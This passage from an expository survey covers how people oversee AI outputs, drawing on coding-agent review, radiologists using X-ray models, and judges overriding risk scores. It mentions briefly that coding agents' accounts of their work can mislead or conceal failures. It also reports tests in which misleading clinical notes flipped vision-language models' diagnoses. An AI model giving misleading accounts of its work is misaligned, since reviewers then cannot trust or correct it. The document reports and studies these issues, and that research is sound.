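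Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people learned how far to trust search engines, so they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

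The programming experiment supports the argument's claim that people often review agents badly while feeling confident, but not its claim that using agents makes them worse reviewers. Participants with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects. With only 36 participants, the experiment can't rule out a gradual decline, and people who often use agents may differ from others in many ways. Testing the second claim properly would require researchers to follow the same programmers for months, with some of them continuing to write code by hand.

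Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers, including regular work without AI, planted errors to test whether reviewers are still alert, and limits on how long one person reviews. These would take up time that people use agents to save.

### What the agent and the reviewer each lack

The requirements in the programming experiment were all written down, but ordinary requests leave much more out. A gym manager who asks an agent to tidy the timetable may know that back-to-back classes have different instructors and must stay separate, but may not think to tell the agent, which has only the code and the request. Such gaps appear to be common. Dissanayake and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Ningzhi Tang and colleagues (2026), who studied mismatches between what developers wanted and what agents understood, built or reported.

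A reviewer who receives finished code from an agent lacks what a programmer knows after writing a function: which alternatives they rejected, which cases they were unsure about and which shortcuts they meant to fix later. Much of this may be in the agent's log, but logs are long and dense, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents' accounts of their work can mislead or conceal failures. The reviewer is in the position of Bainbridge's operator who walks into the control room after the alarm, but the reviewer may get no warning that something is wrong.

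As a result, the agent and the manager may both miss a misunderstanding. If the agent merges the back-to-back classes, it has no reason to mention the instructors. The manager sees a tidy timetable and doesn't know that the agent had to guess. If either brought up the missing fact, it would change the decision.

An agent could ask for the missing context. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed much of the detail from descriptions of real software problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents solved more of the problems when they could ask, because their questions recovered important information. But the models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and they tended not to ask unless the researchers encouraged them to.

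Newer models may recognize gaps more often. The simulated user was also more helpful than many real users, since it had the answers ready and never tired of questions. A real manager may not have an answer ready, or may find the question pointless because the answer is obvious to them.

A manager can answer a clarifying question, such as "Should a class that ends at 10 stay separate from one that starts at 10?", by supplying a fact, without reading any code. If the agent instead requests approval, as in "May I edit the timetable file?", it is asking the manager to check an action, and the easy answer is yes. But the agent can only ask the clarifying question after recognizing that the original request could be read either way.

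## Radiologists who see the patient's history when the model does not

When a coding agent misreads a request, neither the agent nor the programmer may detect that a fact is missing. Missing context is often easier to identify in radiology. A doctor who orders a chest X-ray sends a note about the patient, and the radiologist reads both the note and the image, while many AI tools analyse only the image. The radiologist therefore has the missing context and can easily learn that the model lacks it. It is uncertain whether the history still changes the diagnosis once the radiologist has seen the model's prediction.

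Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on 227 professional radiologists, and revised their analysis in November 2025. In their example of why history matters, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the same patch could be blood.

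### Four ways to read an X-ray

Participants always saw the X-ray. The experiment independently varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI prediction, giving four conditions. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The prediction was a set of probabilities from CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients.

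CheXpert did not use patients' histories. Hospitals record them, but American privacy rules require someone to check free text by hand before researchers can use it, which makes large training sets hard to build. Participants learned from the instructions that the model used only the X-ray. They also saw 50 examples of its output and took a test of their understanding before they could start.

For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to report the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs.

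Most participants (159) each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and saw no patient twice. This design measures average effects well, but it can't show how a prediction changes one radiologist's view of one patient. Another 33 radiologists, from a hospital group in Vietnam, therefore read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap was meant to let them forget, and it seems to have worked, because their answers moved towards the model's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The last 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the prediction and then again with it. They couldn't have remembered the prediction during the first reading, but a second look at an X-ray may help by itself.

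### The experts' standard

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the judgment of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, who read every case with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if these experts' average probability for it was above 50%.

An expert consensus can be wrong. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors use the tests that do exist mainly on patients whose X-rays already look suspicious, so medical records could not provide a better standard for every patient. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other standards, including a lower threshold and one based on the other participants' answers, and the pattern of results held.

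All of these standards still rest on radiologists' opinions, and the experts had read the same notes as the participants who were given the history. If a note wrongly suggested pneumonia and misled both groups, the experiment would have counted the participants' mistake as a correct answer. Some of the measured benefit of history could therefore be agreement between people who had read the same notes. The standard was also somewhat unfavourable to the model, which was scored against experts who had seen the history when it had not.

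### What history and the prediction each added

The main measure of error was the gap between a radiologist's reported probability and the experts' verdict, which counted as 0 or 1. A radiologist who reported 30% for a condition that the experts judged absent was off by 0.30. The average gap across the experiment was 0.22.

Seeing the history reduced the gap by 4.0%, or a little under 0.01, which is statistically significant but small. The experiment may understate the value of history in a hospital because it included only patients with no earlier X-ray, so nobody could check whether a shadow was new. *CheXthought* (2026), a larger dataset, also suggests a small benefit. Among readers of the same image, those who referred to the clinical context in their reasoning were on average 1.38 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. Readers chose whether to mention the context, so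 this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

Participants did not improve significantly on average when they saw the model's prediction, although the model was more accurate than 78% of them. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used for the pneumonia models, it scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's answer with the model's prediction scored 0.88, so using both could give better results than using the model alone. Seeing the prediction did influence participants, reducing the distance between their answers and the model's by 18.3%.

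Gains and losses nearly cancel in the average. The prediction helped radiologists when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when the probability was middling. It also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would have been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. The experiment had too few patients with predictions above 80% to show much about the effect of high probabilities.

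A prospective study of four commercial AI products had similar results. Some radiologists read X-rays 6 to 17 seconds faster with AI but no more accurately, and false positives increased, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*.

### The belief-updating formula

The definition of the value of information implies that more information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly. The radiologists must therefore have been using the prediction incorrectly, at least when the model was uncertain. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those given by Bayes' rule.

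Let ω be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. Let $s_H$ be the radiologist's own information, from the X-ray and any history, and let $s_A$ be the model's prediction. The correct probabilities are π, and *p* is what the radiologist believes after seeing both. The formula is:

$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid s_A,s_H)}{p(\omega=0\mid s_A,s_H)} = b\,\log\frac{\pi(s_A\mid\omega=1,\tilde{s})}{\pi(s_A\mid\omega=0,\tilde{s})} + d\,\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid s_H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid s_H)}$$

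The left side is the radiologist's final odds, on a logarithmic scale so that pieces of evidence can be added. The middle term is the model's evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the model's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. The last term is the odds from the radiologist's own information. The weights *b* and *d* are how much the radiologist counts the model's evidence and their own.

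A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates the model's likelihood ratio with $\tilde{s} = s_H$, so the ratio measures what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. People can depart from this in two ways.

Radiologists can get the weights wrong. Automation neglect means giving a machine's advice too little weight relative to one's own information, so that *b* is smaller than *d*. Automation bias means giving the advice too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87, which is strong automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment, where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability.

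Radiologists can also leave $\tilde{s}$ empty, treating the model's prediction as independent of their own reading. Because both come from the same X-ray, they are in effect counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect.

### One shadow, counted twice

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The model then flags the patient because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who treats the flag as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%.

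The difference can change the patient's care. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the participants' recommendations that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed diagnosis. A radiologist with those values should recommend follow-up when the probability is above one in three, so the patient gets follow-up at 64% and none at 31%.

Automation neglect reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it. With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.87, the formula gives 41% for this patient, which is still high enough for follow-up. If the model had instead detected a second, unrelated sign that the radiologist missed, with the same likelihood ratio of 4, the correct probability would be 64%, but the radiologist would still report 41%. That answer is too high when the model's prediction repeats what the radiologist saw and too low when it adds new information. To do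 better, the radiologist has to know what the prediction was based on, which a probability alone doesn't show.

Double counting can move people's estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 50% chance of it, and the model predicts 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence becomes more worried, because 30% is higher than 10%. But a fairly accurate model has analysed the same X-ray and rated it less suspicious than the radiologist did, which may be a reason to worry less. In the experiment, when the model predicted between 20% and 60%, participants raised their estimates on average after seeing the prediction, although the correct calculation would have lowered them.

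Automation neglect alone could not have caused this harm. A radiologist who asks what the prediction adds, but gives the answer too little weight, moves in the right direction and stops short. Any decision that changes is then one that a perfect reasoner would have changed too. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the formula, and the one with double counting fitted the data far better than the other two. They then used their estimates to sort the readings by what double counting should do to them, and compared this with what happened:

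| Predicted effect of seeing the model's output | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Better, because radiologists move the right way without overshooting | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Uncertain, because they move the right way but may overshoot | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Worse, because they move the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which explains why there was no benefit on average. The evidence for double counting is good, though Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. They also leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a mistaken idea of how the model works, and the two problems would need different training.

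An image model's output may also reflect some of the patient's history, even though the model never received it. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026) estimated each patient's probability of having a diagnosis before the X-ray, then rebalanced the test data so that this probability no longer predicted the diagnosis. The models performed worse on the rebalanced data, possibly because they partly detect how ill a patient already was. If so, a radiologist who starts from the model's figure and then adjusts for the history will count some of that history twice, despite having been correctly told that the model used only the X-ray.

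### Radiologist alone or model alone

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray: the model, a radiologist, or a radiologist who can see the model's prediction. When the model was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the model alone did best. When the model was uncertain, radiologists did better than the model, and they did best when they had not seen its prediction. Having a radiologist read the X-ray with the prediction was therefore rarely the best choice, and it also took radiologists about 4% longer.

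The best way to divide cases also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the model's at nothing. For airspace opacity, the model should decide nearly every case if a missed one costs less than $100. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The recommendation to keep radiologists and the model apart therefore rests on the two errors, and training that corrected them would undermine it. A later section covers tests of rules for dividing cases between people and models.

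This division assigns each case by the model's prediction alone, so if the model confidently finds nothing, nobody reads the note saying that the patient has been coughing blood. The model did better on average in such cases, and that average includes patients like this one. But a hospital that adopted the rule would lose the chance to catch them unless it also used the history to decide which cases go to a radiologist.

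### Whether the prediction crowds out the history

Agarwal and colleagues found that history helped about as much, on average, with the prediction on the screen as without it, and the difference was not significant. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines the cases where history should matter most and reaches a more worrying conclusion.

Without AI, seeing the patient's history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed benchmark, and the improvement was largest where the history was most useful. When radiologists saw the AI prediction together with the history, this pattern reversed, and they ended up further from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

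Even a perfect reasoner would gain less from the history after seeing the AI's prediction, because the prediction makes the information from the image more precise and leaves less uncertainty for the history to resolve. The paper calculates this rational loss and finds that the actual loss was about 2.6 times as large. In an invented example, suppose that history adds 10 points of accuracy without AI, and would still add 8 for a perfect reasoner with AI. The rational loss is 2 points, so the actual loss would be 5.2 points and history would add only 4.8.

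The radiologists stayed as active as before, but they engaged less with the patient's history and their answers were closer to the AI's. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in all groups of radiologists except the most skilled.

The paper very probably uses the data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, though its abstract does not name the source. The team published those data in 2025 as Collab-CXR. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes 227 radiologists reading 324 cases with and without AI and with and without history. The INSEAD design matches this, and other researchers have reused the data, including in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026). If the data are the same, the crowding-out result is a closer analysis of the original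 experiment, not independent confirmation of it. The result would also have the same limits, because the radiologists read old cases and had no responsibility for the patients.

Sorting cases by how much the history helped also carries a statistical risk. Some cases will rank high by luck, because the radiologists who saw the history happened to do well on them, and other radiologists will then do worse on the same cases simply because that luck doesn't repeat. The finding that radiologists engaged less with the history is more secure because it doesn't depend on this sorting.

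Radiologists stayed close to the AI but also gave it too little weight. Both findings can be true because closeness compares a radiologist's answer with what they would have said alone, while automation neglect compares it with the best possible answer. Suppose a radiologist would say 20% alone, the model says 60%, and the best combination of the two is 50%. A radiologist who answers 30% has moved closer to the model but still underused it.

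The updating formula could not have revealed crowding out, because it combines everything the radiologist knows into a single term. That term comes from the radiologist's reading without AI, so the formula assumes that the radiologist has the same information when the prediction appears. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for random differences between the two readings. But if the prediction regularly leads radiologists to skim the history, the difference isn't random, and they have less information of their own when it is supposed to complement the model. A radiologist can then underuse both the prediction and the history.

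### Overrides in a working hospital system

Participants in an experiment have little time to learn how far to trust a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists for up to five years after a large American health system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after the tool's introduction. The tool analyses each scan and either flags a clot or doesn't. A flag moves the scan to the front of the queue and shows the radiologist the suspicious region.

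Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected fewer flags with experience, from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether radiologists learned that the flags were reliable or slipped into automation bias. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid liability for missed clots. Whatever the reason, the weight radiologists gave the tool changed a great deal within two years, so the automation neglect in a short experiment may not describe people who use a model every day.

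Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Those who opened the tool's evidence most often before signing their reports and those who opened it least often both agreed with its flags 81% of the time, compared with 91% for radiologists in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists bypass the tool while others examine its evidence and find reasons to reject it. A hospital that tracked only overrides could not tell the two groups apart.

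Follow-up scans give limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI assistance, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. On 31%, the radiologist again saw a clot and the tool again did not flag one, and on 15% both found one. Where the radiologist had rejected a flag, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both found one on 31%.

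The 54% figure does not show how many of these overrides were mistakes. Patients with a clot usually get blood thinners, so the clot may be gone by the second scan. When the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of second scans. The samples are also small. The percentages imply about 48 rescanned patients in the first group of disagreements and 26 in the second. Doctors also chose whom to rescan, presumably because something still worried them. In about eight patients, the radiologist rejected the tool's flag, but both found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed those clots the first time, or they may have formed afterwards.

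The study also does not establish whether the patients' history explains the overrides. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected the patients' symptoms, blood tests and earlier clots to check how the hospitals assigned patients to radiologists. They do not report whether radiologists overrode the tool more often when the history contradicted it, which would be the most direct evidence that missing context caused the overrides.

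### Models that can read the history

CheXpert could not have used a patient's history, but vision-language models can, because they take text as well as images. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to generative AI. Several tests from 2026 show what such models do with a patient's history.

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) gave ten models 240 chest X-rays and asked them to choose one of 12 labels. Sometimes the models also received the clinical indication, the referring doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. In other runs, the researchers rewrote the indication to suggest a wrong diagnosis, or supplied a misleading preliminary note of the kind a colleague might leave. The table gives the accuracy of the three commercial models.

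| Model | X-ray only | True indication | Misleading indication | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 31.7% | 20.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 37.1% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 30.8% | 25.8% | 10.4% |

All three did better with the true indication, so they can make some use of the history. But text could also override a correct reading of the image. Across the ten models, a misleading indication changed 45.6% of the answers that had been right from the X-ray alone, a misleading note changed 78.1%, and even the true indication changed 31.3%.

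These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a model that is used carefully. Accuracy was so low that some of the "correct" answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change would alter. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not report a conflict between the note and the image. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 changed fewer answers when the prompt warned it about such conflicts. One radiologist prepared all the cases.

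Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found a more extreme effect on a simpler task, telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones. When they swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. When they swapped the image instead, it fell only to 82%. The paper describes the text in some places as clinical history and in others as the radiology report, a radiologist's account of what the X-ray shows. GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone, so the text evidently gave away much of the answer. Relying on a radiologist's report is a different mistake from relying on a vague note about a cough. Including as many as five irrelevant reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, barely affected GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

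High accuracy doesn't show that a model has used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a medical model given only the text of yes-or-no questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that were also given the X-ray.

None of these tests included a radiologist, so they can't show whether giving the model the patient's history would make the radiologist and model more accurate together. *From Bench to Bedside*, a prospective study from 2025, put key parts of the history into the model's prompt and randomly assigned six radiologists to work with or without the model's draft reports. But it compared having a draft with having none, so isolating the effect of the history would require a third group whose drafts came from a model that had seen only the image.

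Giving a model the history also creates a new risk of double counting. If the notes mention heart failure, the model may raise its estimate, and a radiologist who believes it used only the X-ray will read the same notes and raise the estimate again. One sentence in the instructions was enough to tell radiologists that the CheXpert model had no history, but when a model receives selected parts of the record, radiologists have to know which parts it received for each patient.

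## Judges and child-welfare screeners who override a risk score

Bail judges and child-welfare screeners see a risk score and can override it by deciding against its recommendation. Their decisions take effect the same day, whereas the radiologists in the experiment were reading old cases.

The argument for letting judges and child-welfare screeners override a risk score is that they have facts the model lacks. A bail judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The score comes from administrative records such as age, past convictions and pending charges, so it can't reflect that the defendant seems confused or that a relative has promised to drive them to court. A screener on a child-abuse hotline decides whether to send an investigator to a family. The score draws on official records about the family, while the screener hears what the caller saw that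 morning and can ask questions. It is less clear that judges and screeners use this extra information well.

### A few chosen facts or many fixed ones

*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. It compares an algorithm, which uses many facts but the same ones for everybody, with a human evaluator, who uses fewer but can choose the ones that matter for the person being evaluated. The paper opens with the surgeon Atul Gawande's remark that a formula may be good at predicting who will go to the cinema next week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg will predict better.

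In the model, *n* yes-or-no facts determine an outcome, such as how ill someone is. Both evaluators know a few standard facts. The rest are unusual ones, and nobody knows beforehand what any of them implies. The human can learn at most a share α of the *n* facts. If *U*(*H*) is the person's payoff when the human learns the set of unusual facts *H*, the value of context is the gain from the best possible choice of *H* over learning none of them:

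$$v=\max_{|H|\le \alpha n}U(H)-U(\varnothing)$$

Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected value of *v* shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe each person, which makes about a million possible profiles, and each profile's outcome is an independent random draw with a standard deviation of 1. A human who learns two facts has to average over the 262,144 profiles that fit them, and an average of that many draws is almost the same whichever two facts the human learned. Even the best of the 211 ways to choose up to two facts will typically move the estimate by less than 0.01. An algorithm given 18 facts averages over only four profiles, including the person's own, so its estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Iakovlev and Liang find that, under mild conditions, 14 facts in total are enough for an algorithm given 90% of them to beat a human given 10%.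 This holds for people who benefit from an accurate evaluation, while those who lose from accuracy should prefer the human.

The theorem applies only when people don't know what the unusual facts mean, so it excludes the broken leg, which everybody knows will keep someone from going to the cinema. The value of context can stay high if only a few facts matter, or if people know in advance which ones do. Iakovlev and Liang also set aside information that the algorithm isn't allowed to have, and they compare an algorithm with a human who doesn't use one. So the theorem can't settle whether judges should override scores, but it does suggest checking whether judges know which of their extra facts predict anything.

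### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers can't answer this question directly from court records, because a court learns about pretrial misconduct only for defendants it released. Pretrial misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 90 of them and detains the other ten because of threats described in their files. Nine of the 90 commit misconduct. The court's records can't show how many of the ten would have committed misconduct if released. If five would have, the judge prevented five incidents and the misconduct rate under the algorithm would have been 14%, but if none would have, the judge jailed ten people without preventing any misconduct and the algorithm's rate would have been 9%.

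Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. When a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining, the outcome can be observed. But judges presumably release the defendants who look safest, so these outcomes are weak evidence about the others whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

Child-welfare agencies have the same problem, because they learn what an investigation would find only if a screener orders one. This problem also affects the data used to train the scores. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that the usual statistical corrections assume past decision-makers saw nothing relevant that the model lacks. That assumption is false if screeners heard something important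 on the phone that isn't in the model's data.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, which was about 16% of cases. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

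A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct without being a good predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Let *Y*\* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct when released. Let $D_j$ be 1 if judge *j* would release the defendant, *a*(*X*) the algorithm's score, and *s*(*j*) the cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge does. The effect of the judge's discretion is:

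$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}[Y^*\mid D_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y^*\mid a(X)\le s(j)]$$

A positive number means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. The court's records give the first term. The second has to be estimated because it includes defendants whom judges detained.

Shifts determine which judge hears a case, so judges who work at similar times get similar defendants, and some of those judges release nearly everyone. For each score cutoff, Angelova and colleagues plotted every judge's release rate for defendants below it against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below the cutoff went free, as they would under the algorithm.

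Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The result held across many variations of the analysis. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and 91% did when they weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. A judge's performance in the first half of the period also predicted performance in the second half, so the differences between judges weren't just luck. The version they published in 2025 reports the same 90% figure.

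Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This finding is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. It also implies, oddly, that the defendants the judges detained were safer than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, while the extended line gives a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. For both figures to be right, the detained defendants' rate would have to be only about 9%. If the line ended one standard error higher, at 15.7%, that rate would be about 15%, and the judges would look roughly as good as chance, which is still poor.

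### What the better judges did with their information

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To see what set such judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into a weaker group, who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of everyone else. The stronger group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm, so comparing the two groups should understate how much the judges who beat the algorithm differ from the rest.

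The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in, but judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

Angelova and colleagues then built a model for each group that predicted the judges' release decisions from the same inputs the algorithm used. If the judges had followed these predictions, the defendants released by the two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates. The stronger judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. Since the models already accounted for the information the algorithm had, the difference presumably came from information it lacked or from inconsistency in the judges' decisions.

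Most of that information was in a written report, which included things the algorithm ignored, such as the detailed charge, the defendant's address, and warnings from a pretrial officer that the defendant might be dangerous or mentally ill. Judges in this court generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. Because the judges had so little contact with defendants, the study is weak evidence about what judges learn from meeting them.

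The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing than the stronger judges to release people with an officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which did predict misconduct. The broken-leg argument depends on the human knowing what the unusual fact means, but many of these judges apparently misjudged a relevant fact they had in front of them.

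The weaker judges also reacted to facts with no bearing on the case. After they heard a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The drop was mostly in releases of defendants the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among the people released did not fall detectably.

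In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. In court, they were 9 percentage points more likely to impose conditions on drugs and alcohol and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Treatment or supervision might prevent misconduct, so some of the stronger judges may have done better by changing what defendants did rather than by predicting it. The comparison with the algorithm can't separate these two explanations because it treats a released defendant's misconduct as fixed, whatever conditions the judge imposes.

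### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

All of those judges saw the algorithm's scores, so the study can't show how well they would have decided without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether the judge saw an algorithm's scores. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates risk scores from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge either imposes cash bail, which the defendant has to pay to get out, or releases the defendant on a signature. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the assessment in about half of them.

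In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), show how often the judge and the assessment agreed:

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the assessment | 20.7% | 17.1% |
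| Judge harsher than the assessment | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. To find out whether it also improved decisions, the team had to look at unnecessary bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. The total number of these cases can't be observed because of selective labels, but random assignment lets the team measure how the assessment changes it. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and in each the same unknown number of people, *N*, would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 600 of those *N* people without the assessment and 620 with it. Unnecessary bail then changes by (*N* − 620) − (*N* − 600) = −20 cases, whatever *N* is.

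By this measure, the assessment did not significantly change how often the judge erred by imposing unnecessary bail or by releasing someone who was then arrested again. Earlier evidence on such scores conflicts. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, cite one before-and-after study in which missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% after a similar reform, and another in which they eventually rose.

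No court let the assessment decide by itself, so its performance alone has to be estimated from the cases where the judge disagreed with it. The outcome of release is known where the judge released someone despite a recommendation of bail, but not where the judge imposed bail despite a recommendation of release, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range from the most to the least favourable possibility. Even with that range, the assessment alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The share of cases where a released defendant was arrested again did not clearly differ between the two. Llama 3, an older open-weight language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs.

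Whether the judge decides better than the assessment depends on how bad one considers unnecessary bail. When the outcome measured is a new arrest, the data favour the judge only if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and it did not favour the assessment at any ratio the team tried. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also report that the same judge decided cases with and without the assessment, so the findings may not apply to other judges.

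The trial and the study of 62 judges measure different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. In the cases where the Dane County judge worked without the assessment, it would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Following an algorithm that recommends bail so much more often would almost inevitably lead to more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only the ranking. The Wisconsin assessment may rank defendants well but have its cutoff in the wrong place. If so, the county could fix much of the problem by moving the cutoff, without any new information about defendants.

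### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a better reputation for overrides, partly because of a software fault. Their tool estimates a child's risk from administrative data. For a time, it miscalculated some inputs about families' past contact with child welfare, so it displayed wrong scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

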